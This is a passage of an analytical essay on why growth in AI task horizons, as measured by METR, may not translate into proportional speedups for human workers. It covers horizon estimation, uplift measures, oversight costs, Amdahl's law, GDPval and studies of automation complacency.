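# Why autonomous task horizons may not predict how much AI speeds up human workers

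## What a task horizon measures and what a speedup measures

A task horizon measures what an AI system can do when it works alone. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system completes at a given success rate. A system with a 50% task horizon of five hours completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person five hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has found that the horizons of leading systems grow exponentially.

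A speedup is the human time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the human time it takes with AI. A worker who needs three hours for what used to take six has a speedup of two. The ratio falls below one when AI slows people down, as it did in a 2025 METR trial with experienced open-source developers.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that introduced the task horizon measure, calls it "unclear how this corresponds to real-world impact". Forecasters are often less cautious and infer speedups from horizons. They argue that if AI systems can finish jobs twice as long every few months, the people who hand them those jobs should get faster at roughly the same rate. This matters most in AI research, because researchers who kept getting faster would build better AI systems sooner, and those systems would speed them up again.

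The inference holds only if success on METR's tasks carries over to people's paid work, and if a task that an AI system can finish stops taking up human time. The way METR calculates the task horizon doesn't guarantee either condition.

### How METR estimates a horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, which numbered 170 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Sixty-six are single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take one minute to about 30 hours and cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. In one that takes about an hour, the solver works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a script to do it. The remaining seven are machine learning research problems that take about eight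 hours each.

Skilled people who know the field, but have no background on the particular task, then attempt most of the tasks against the clock. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. AI agents (language models with software that lets them run commands and edit files) attempt the same tasks, and a program scores the results. For each model METR now has a set of task lengths and a success rate at each. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks down towards zero on very long ones. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of human time, and the 50% horizon is the point where it crosses one half. In symbols:

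p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply p(t) falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is 1.39/β doublings below h. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

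METR has estimated a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model. If the usual ratio of five between the 50% and 80% horizons applies, its 80% horizon is about 64 minutes. The same curve implies a 56% chance of success on a four-hour task and a 20% chance on a task of nearly 27 hours. The model therefore fails many tasks well below its 50% horizon and completes some far above it.

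The curve has only two parameters, which limits how much can be inferred from its ends. In a note on the method's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors at METR points out that the 80% horizon is not an independent estimate. If a model improves only on very hard tasks, the whole curve tilts, and its 80% horizon can fall. Horizons at 99% reliability can't feasibly be measured, because that would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost no errors in the tasks.

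### Horizons at the end of 2026

In the original paper, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later revised its task suite, increasing the total to 228 tasks and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days with the new suite, compared with 165 days with the old one.

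In November 2026, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold each year, compared with a little more than threefold when it doubled every seven months.

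| Model | 50% task horizon | 95% confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | METR |

The error bars have grown along with the horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model had succeeded at nearly every task in the suite. When that happens, the point where the curve crosses one half depends on a handful of long tasks. The lengths of those tasks are also uncertain, since METR had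 timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates too.

Uncertainty in how long tasks take humans seems to affect the level of the horizons much more than their trend. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time could also be off if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a bias the analyst could not test.

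METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere the relation is close to METR's straight line. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The seventeenfold rise from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 3.7 crossed the flat range, so part of it required little gain in capability. Today's horizons are well above that range, which makes recent growth more meaningful than the growth of 2023 and 2024. But multiplying the horizon by a given factor still doesn't represent a fixed gain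 in capability, so we shouldn't expect it to produce a fixed amount of speedup.

### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that mostly favour AI. They are self-contained, so a newcomer can solve them from the instructions alone. In the suites behind the table, a program scores every task, and none of the tasks involves other people, although most jobs that last for months do. According to the METR author's note on limitations, it is unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. It could describe an AI system that replaces an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or an AI system that needs no manager, and results on the tasks would not show which.

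AI companies train their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check the answer, as it can for METR's tasks. In the November update, METR therefore tried some work that a program cannot check. It had models design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at this kind of work too. On evaluation design, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR calculates a doubling time for code, but it has too few of these tasks to do the same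 for judgment yet.

The horizon measures a task's length by how long a person would take, not by how long the agent runs. An agent that succeeds at a five-hour task usually finishes much sooner. A horizon measured on one kind of work may not apply to another. METR's follow-up found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. A 50% horizon of five hours does not mean people can safely hand over every shorter job.

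How long a task takes also depends heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues timed outside contractors and the code's maintainers on some of METR's own pull requests (proposed changes to a software project). The contractors took five to 18 times longer. The horizon matched the agents' performance when the researchers used the contractors' times. A task that counts as five hours on METR's scale might therefore take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour, and the maintainer's speedup has to be calculated from that shorter time.

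Some evidence suggests, however, that a horizon measured on tidy tasks could be too high by some constant factor and still grow at the right rate. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. The trend in horizons also held on SWE-bench Verified, which takes its problems from real software projects.

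OpenAI's study *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) that the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rate ranged from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training runs.

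These rates are far below what METR's chart would suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons and found that projections from the chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal reports Naam's real-world horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The comparison is indirect because Naam inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on a broader index of benchmarks. Real workloads also include some tasks that nobody could complete as described, which lowers an 80% horizon in particular.

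Still, such details are too small to explain the gap, and OpenAI's own numbers suggest where it comes from. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the two October figures, with each band placed at its midpoint on the logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The March figures give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. A curve drawn through two points is very rough, and the 80% values lie well outside the bands. But if the pattern is real, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon barely grew. A worker who needs dependable results would then have noticed much less progress than the 50% horizon implies.

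Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it tested six models on its own staff's real tasks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### Three measures of uplift

Even a perfect horizon would leave open what "faster" means. People who get access to AI do not go on doing the same things in less time. They change what they do. In a note on productivity, METR therefore separates three measures of uplift, its word for the productivity effect of AI:

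- Uplift on old tasks is the time that a typical day's work from before AI takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks that people choose once they have AI.
- Uplift in value is the value of what they produce with AI, divided by the value of what they produced before, after they have rearranged their work.

METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

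The engineer's old day's work, four documents and four pull requests, used to take eight hours and now takes six, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work, four documents and eight pull requests, would have taken 12 hours before AI and now takes eight, an uplift of 50%. METR supposes that the value of a day's output is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. By that measure, the same engineer's daily output has risen from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, an increase of 41%.

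The reason for this order is general, and METR traces it to the economic theory of price indices. Uplift on old tasks understates the benefit because it ignores the gain from shifting towards work that AI has made faster. Uplift on new tasks overstates the benefit because it counts the time a worker without AI would need for a mix of tasks that nobody would have chosen before AI. Uplift in value lies between them. The order assumes that people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. It can reverse if they misjudge that help badly enough.

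The three measures drift apart as AI gets better at one of the two tasks. METR works through a second case, in which AI makes pull requests five times faster. When the engineer splits the day evenly, the three measures are the harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means of 1 and the speedup on pull requests, so it is easy to carry the example further:

| Speedup on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
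|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| 5 times | +67% | +124% | +200% |
| 100 times | +98% | +900% | +4,950% |

In the bottom row, uplift on old tasks approaches a ceiling of +100%, because the documents still take half of the old day however fast the pull requests become. The value figure depends heavily on METR's formula, under which many extra pull requests can make up for a shortage of documents. If each pull request needed its own document, all three measures would be +98%. So even a hundredfold speedup on one kind of task could increase useful output anywhere from twofold to tenfold, depending on how well that task can substitute for the others.

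The same difficulty affects estimates for the whole economy. METR discusses a 2025 estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that put the productivity gain from Anthropic's chatbot Claude at about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude in about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it made those tasks five times faster, so they multiplied 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5. METR thinks the result is probably too high because people bring Claude the jobs it does best, such as translating a paragraph, and the speedup on those may not apply to other work in the same category.

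Long horizons make this selection stronger. METR notes that coding agents can now complete some software projects that would take a person days or weeks, and it expects people to take on more such projects. It calls a task a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it quick, and if its value is far below that of the time it would once have taken. Suppose an engineer spends one hour getting an agent to build an internal dashboard that would have taken the engineer 40 hours, a speedup of 40. If the engineer would have given up at most two hours of other work to have the dashboard, the hour has produced two hours' worth of value.

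## Where the worker's time goes when a four-hour job is given to an agent

An engineer who has an agent build a whole dashboard still spends an hour explaining what it should do, checking the result and fixing what the agent got wrong. A longer task horizon means fewer failures, so there is less to fix. It does much less to shorten the explaining and checking, and the time these take limits how much a longer horizon can speed up workers.

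The human time on a delegated task has three parts:

- The handoff cost is the time a person spends specifying the task and getting back into it when the work returns.
- The verification cost is the time a person spends deciding whether the output is good enough to use.
- The repair cost is the time a person spends correcting or redoing the work after the agent has failed.

The person pays the handoff and verification costs every time, but the repair cost only after a failure. If the agent succeeds with probability p, then:

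expected human time = S + V + (1 − p) × R

A worker who delegates a task spends an average of S + V + (1 − p)R hours on it, where S is the time spent handing it off, V the time spent verifying the result, R the time spent repairing a failure and p the agent's success rate. If the task takes T hours by hand, the speedup is T divided by this sum, and delegating saves time whenever the sum is less than T. When a failure means doing the whole task by hand, R equals T, so delegating saves time only if the agent's success rate exceeds the share of the task's length spent on specifying and checking, or p > (S + V)/T.

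The formula leaves out the agent's running time, which is right only if the worker has something else to do meanwhile. It also assumes that the worker catches every failure.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a task takes four hours by hand. Specifying it for an agent takes 24 minutes and checking the output takes 48 minutes. If the agent fails, the worker does the whole task by hand. The agent's success rate, p, comes from a simplified version of METR's curve, p = 1/(1 + T/h), where T is the time the task takes by hand and h is the 50% horizon. Delegating saves time on average when p exceeds 0.3, which requires a horizon longer than about an hour and 43 minutes.

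| 50% task horizon | Success rate on the task | Expected human time | Speedup on the task | Speedup on a job twice as long, half of it delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% | 3.2 hours | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| 8 hours | 67% | 2.53 hours | 1.58 | 1.22 |
| 16 hours | 80% | 2 hours | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| 64 hours | 94% | 1.44 hours | 2.79 | 1.47 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 1.2 hours | 3.33 | 1.54 |

The horizon grows 16-fold from the first row to the fourth, while the speedup grows 2.2-fold. An agent that never failed would still leave 1.2 hours of human work, so the speedup can't exceed 3.33. The speedup is already 2.56 at a horizon of 40 hours, roughly the work week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra, so a longer horizon could raise it by at most another 30%.

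This kind of ceiling holds whatever the shape of the curve. Lijo (2026) proves in *Counting the Bandages* that, at any agent error rate, the speedup cannot exceed the time the job takes unaided divided by the total time the worker spends specifying it, waiting for the agent and checking the result. Accuracy benchmarks don't measure any of these times.

The simplified curve slightly overstates the speedup at long horizons because it puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon, while METR usually finds about a fifth. With METR's ratio, the speedup at a 64-hour horizon would be 2.6 instead of 2.79. The assumption about repairs matters more. If a failed attempt leaves enough usable work that repairing it takes two hours, the speedup at a four-hour horizon rises from 1.25 to 1.82. The maximum speedup stays the same, so a longer horizon can add less.

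An agent with a 50% success rate can also be reliably good at some tasks and reliably bad at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent running GPT-5, given tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose the same pattern holds for four-hour tasks at a four-hour horizon, and the worker can recognise the tasks the agent would always fail and do those by hand. The average time per task then falls from 3.2 hours to 2.8, and the speedup rises from 1.25 to 1.43, even though the horizon hasn't changed.

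The worker's time also varies widely around these averages. At a 16-hour horizon, four tasks in five take the worker 1.2 hours and the fifth takes 5.2, longer than doing it without the agent. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern: AI lowers the average time per task but makes very long tasks more common, because some work comes back after a reviewer misses an error. When other work is waiting for the same person, one long repair delays all of it, so the average speedup can overstate how much sooner work gets finished.

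### Amdahl's law

The last column of the table applies Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer gives diminishing returns. If a share f of the original time goes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

In the table, the four-hour task is half of an eight-hour job and the worker does the other half by hand, so f is 0.5. The speedup on the whole job rises only from 1.11 to 1.47 as the horizon grows from four to 64 hours, and it cannot exceed 1.54.

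*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design. If engineers spend a fifth of their time writing candidate designs and AI makes that step 20 times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1.235. If that step took no time, the factor would be 1.25. The paper adds that steps can overlap in real work. People can sometimes check one part while an agent generates another, which saves more time. But making the agent faster may save no time if it already finishes before a scheduled review.

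The share f can also grow if better agents help with specification, debugging or verification. At a 64-hour horizon, raising f from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the speedup on the whole job from 1.47 to 2.36, while an unlimited horizon with f still at 0.5 would increase it only to 1.54. In this example, the worker gains more from an agent that can help with more kinds of work than from one that is more reliable at the same work.

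### How oversight grows with the length of the task

So far this section has assumed a four-hour task. But people with better agents hand over bigger jobs, which is the main reason to expect speedups to keep up with horizons. If a worker could delegate a 64-hour project with the same 1.2 hours of specifying and checking, the maximum speedup would be 53 times. A project 16 times longer probably takes more time to specify and check, so the maximum depends on how much more.

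| How specifying and checking grow with task length | Time for a 64-hour task | Ceiling | Speedup at a 64-hour horizon | Speedup at a 640-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.2 hours | 53 | 1.93 | 9.1 |
| With its square root | 4.8 hours | 13.3 | 1.74 | 6.0 |
| In proportion | 19.2 hours | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.6 |

If oversight time grows in proportion to task length, the maximum speedup is 3.33 times for a task of any size, so delegating longer tasks doesn't raise it. If oversight grows with the square root of length, the maximum for a 64-hour task is four times higher. But workers get close to these maximums only when the agent's horizon is much longer than the task. With a 64-hour horizon, the agent fails half the time on a 64-hour task, and redoing the work adds an average of 32 hours per attempt, far more than any plausible saving on oversight. With square-root oversight,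 a tenfold speedup on this task would require a failure rate of no more than 2.5%, and therefore a horizon of about 2,500 hours, which is more than a working year. The required horizon would be shorter for workers who can rescue part of a failed project.

Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that human effort grows in proportion to the length of the task. Liang treats a task as a series of decisions, a fixed share of which are novel, meaning the agent can't predict what the person wants. The person has to make those decisions, inspect at least some share of the output, and step in regularly because small errors accumulate. Each of these efforts is proportional to the number of decisions, so a better agent makes every task take less effort to oversee, but the effort still doubles when the task doubles.

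As Liang acknowledges, this result follows directly from the assumptions, so the simulations that reproduce it aren't evidence that real work behaves this way. Liang also describes when it would fail. If tests or formal proofs can establish that the output is correct, checking doesn't have to take longer on longer tasks. If one high-level instruction settles many details, the time spent specifying a task grows more slowly than the task. And if an agent learned what the person wanted as it worked, the instructions it needed could grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. Liang considers this the most likely way the framework could be wrong, but says current agents can't learn this way.

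If tasks grow only as fast as horizons, the number of times a person has to step in to catch accumulating errors stays roughly constant. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 36.6% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error. A person has to check in every 22 steps to keep each stretch of work at least 80% reliable. Liang concludes that the number of check-ins grows in proportion to task length, which is true for a given agent. But an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right can go 223 steps between check-ins, so it needs about as many on a 1,000-step task as the less reliable agent needs on a 100-step task. Reading the output and making the choices that only the person can make still take more work as tasks get longer.

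Checking a task of fixed length could even take less time as agents become more accurate. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises with the time spent looking. In this model, a worker who knows the agent's error rate should cut checking by the same number of minutes each time that rate falls tenfold. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy, for example, saves as much checking time as going from 99% to 99.9%. Below a certain error rate, the worker should stop checking.

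In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, but takes up ten hours if the worker misses it. Checking stops being worth the time when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. On the simplified curve, an agent would reach that error rate on four-hour tasks at a horizon of about 470 hours. The speedup ceiling in the worked example would then jump from 3.33 to 10, because the worker would only have to specify the task. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the successors of models that now have a 40-hour horizon will reach 470 hours in about 13 months. Near such a threshold, a steady rise in the horizon could produce a sudden rise in speedup.

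This has two problems. The logistic curve is least reliable at very low error rates. The worker also has to know that the error rate is that low, and Lijo calculates that this requires auditing 352 drafts of the same kind of task and finding no errors.

### The data needed to convert horizons into speedup

In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper on horizons, warned against using an agent's horizon to infer what work can be delegated to it. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because reliability is critical and checking is hard. On the simplified curve, an agent needs a 196-hour horizon to succeed 98% of the time on a four-hour task. An agent with a 40-hour horizon reaches 98% only on tasks shorter than about 49 minutes.

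Kwa also argues that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention takes longer. In the formula, R rises as 1 − p falls, and the two changes partly cancel. On a four-hour task this effect is limited, because the worker can always discard the attempt and spend four hours redoing it. But the worker first has to discover that something is wrong, which takes longer when the errors are subtle. On a project of several weeks, starting again would take so much time that a long search for the fault may be the better choice.

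Kwa writes that to convert horizons into speedup, researchers would have to measure how people spend their time on a task of a given length with an AI system of a given horizon. They would need separate figures for prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand, which the worked example had to make up. Kwa suggests getting these figures from screen recordings or the logs of coding tools.

The following month, METR (2026) tried a method that needed fewer resources. Its researcher Amy Deng took 5,305 transcripts that seven METR technical staff had generated in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for the parts of each session that succeeded. Deng estimated the time people spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. The ratio of the first estimate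 to the second ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven people, and the person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average.

METR treats these ratios as a soft upper bound on productivity gains. In most of the 34 cases where staff estimated the unaided time themselves, the language model's estimate was higher. The ratios also include work that nobody would otherwise have done. For one staff member whose pull requests METR examined, such work made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time.

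Time spent on work that AI doesn't speed up also limits the total uplift. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a fourfold speedup and four hours in meetings, for a total uplift of 2.5. That figure is uplift on new tasks. If the researcher's day before AI was also half coding and half meetings, uplift on old tasks is only 1.6 by Amdahl's law.

The transcripts don't supply the data Kwa asked for. Deng's method doesn't separate specifying from checking or repairing, and it misses any ten-minute window in which someone only reads the agent's work. All the sessions come from one month, so they can't show how the time changes as horizons grow.

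Epoch AI applied a similar method over a longer period, to 7,524 merged pull requests in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Among the working days of 41 core contributors, the share that produced work that would have taken one engineer more than 24 hours without AI rose from 1% in the last quarter of 2025 to 8% in the second quarter of 2026. Three language models made these time estimates, and for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch didn't measure how many hours the engineers worked, and it regards the result as only an upper bound on the time that AI saved.

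### OpenAI's calculation for professional work

OpenAI had already put measured values into a version of the formula. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare models' work with that of professionals, without telling the experts which was which. On a subset of 220 tasks, a professional needed 404 minutes on average to do the task, and an expert needed 109 minutes to assess a model's output.

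In their calculation, a professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is the model's running time plus the review time, plus 404 minutes multiplied by the chance of failure. They counted an output as good enough only if the expert preferred it to the human's work. They also did the calculation for a professional who tries the model repeatedly before giving up.

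| Model | Outputs that experts preferred | Speedup counting only the model's running time | Speedup with one try | Speedup with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the share of successful outputs tripled, but the speedup with one try rose only from 0.87 to 1.12. At 0.87, a professional using GPT-4o would have lost time. Lijo points out that because review takes 27% of the time the task takes by hand, even a perfect model with GPT-5's running time would give a speedup of at most 3.56. That is close to the ceiling in the four-hour example.

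Some of the assumptions lower the estimated speedup. When other experts rated the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human's, they most often judged them acceptable but not as good, and rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If the professional redid only those, the speedup with one try would be about 2.2. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that people would improve their instructions after a failed attempt and get faster at reviewing.

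Other assumptions favour the models. The calculation includes no time for specifying the task, because every task came with full instructions. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse. The figures for repeated tries assume a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but METR found GPT-5 failed every time on some tasks. The models also won less often on longer tasks, which people would need to delegate for speedups to keep up with horizons.

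### When workers check too little

Neither GDPval's calculation nor the four-hour example accounts for errors that the worker misses. Workers decide how carefully to check, and they may reasonably decide not to check at all. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this decision as a choice between doing a task by hand, delegating it and checking the output, and delegating it without checking. In the model, both worker and employer weigh the chance of success against the worker's effort, but the employer values success more and counts only part of the worker's effort.

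In the paper's main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, who bears 30% of the effort. If a worker is bad at spotting AI errors and the task takes two units of effort, the worker gains by delegating without checking. The chance of success falls by ten percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 units but saves two, a net gain of 0.6. The employer loses 2.6 units from the extra failures and recovers 0.6 from the saved effort, a net loss of two. The worker judged the AI's ability correctly, and timing the task would show a large speedup.

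A stronger model can make this worse. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, and the task takes a worker only one unit of effort. With the weaker AI, delegating would lose the worker 1.4 units to save one, so the worker does the task by hand. With the stronger AI, delegating loses only 0.7 units, so the worker switches, and the success rate on the employer's tasks falls from 75% to 70%. The problem goes away once the AI succeeds more often than the worker, and workers who are good at finding errors can benefit well before then. Huang and colleagues also find that rewarding people for checking, where an employer can observe it, reduces unchecked delegation.

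The records of one clinician, who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI, illustrate how real data could fit the model. With AI, the clinician took 32% less time and got 39.5% of cases completely right, compared with 44.7% alone. The accuracy difference is only two cases, so it is weak evidence about clinicians in general.

An experiment with consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo reanalyses, found a much larger drop in quality. The researchers deliberately chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, a speedup of 1.44, but only 60% got it right. Lijo calculates that using AI on this task was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer later would take less than about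 47 minutes of a consultant's time, which is longer than the whole task took without AI.

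## Experiments with pilots, drivers and plant operators on partial automation

People were accepting machines' mistakes long before consultants accepted wrong answers from GPT-4. Pilots, drivers and plant operators work under partial automation, in which a machine does part of a job and a person supervises it or does the rest. Psychologists have studied these people for decades, and many of their experiments vary how much the machine can do without help, which is also what changes as task horizons grow. The experiments measure how often people notice the machine's failures, how well they take over from it, and how many machines they can supervise at once.

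### The work that automation leaves to people

The best-known account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants. It describes a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

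Taking over from automation is harder than running the plant by hand, because something has usually gone wrong by then and the operator is out of practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around its target. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who now only watches may overshoot too. It is then hard to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from the operator's own corrections.

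Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, might therefore need the most spending on training. Simulators help, but they can't prepare operators for specific faults that no one has anticipated.

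It is also difficult for operators to monitor an automatic controller that was installed because it does the job better than they do. They can't repeat its calculations in real time, so they can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If they have to follow every step, the controller must use methods and a speed that a person can follow, which may make it less efficient. A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

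If Bainbridge is right, a more capable machine leaves fewer failures, but each takes longer to repair because the people who repair them are less practised. Kwa reached the same conclusion about AI agents by arguing that their remaining failures will be more complex. The two effects could add up. But Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and it doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects.

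### Missing the machine's failures

Laboratory studies had found by 1950 that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms should monitor for rare faults, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

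Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people monitor a machine while they are busy with something else. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed low or stayed high for some participants, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

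After about 20 minutes, people who monitored an automated routine with constant reliability while doing other tasks were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues call this complacency. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable.

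Delegating a task to an AI agent saves a worker time only if the worker does something else while the agent runs, and having other tasks made these participants miss failures. A worker who watched a single agent continuously might catch nearly all its mistakes, but would save little or no time.

According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people miss problems that a decision aid doesn't flag, or follow its advice when it's wrong. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. This fits the experiment with consultants, who did worse with GPT-4 than without it even after an introduction to prompting.

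People can also lose time by checking too much. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made every decision themselves, so checking the computer's decisions added to their workload. A more accurate aid wouldn't have helped them unless they had also relied on it.

### Taking over after a failure

In other experiments, researchers let a machine do a task for a while, then make it fail and measure how well people carry on by hand. In one, an expert system automated a navigation task, and people took longer to make decisions after it failed. The delays were associated with low situation awareness, meaning that people had lost track of what was going on. They lost less situation awareness when they had kept more control over the task.

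The effect of automation also depends on which part of the task the machine does. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people worked on a control task at several levels of automation. Having the machine carry out the actions helped while the automation worked, but made people slower or less effective at recovering when it failed.

Researchers later pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. In each experiment, they ranked the conditions by how much the machine did and correlated this ranking with people's results. A correlation of +1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse performance.

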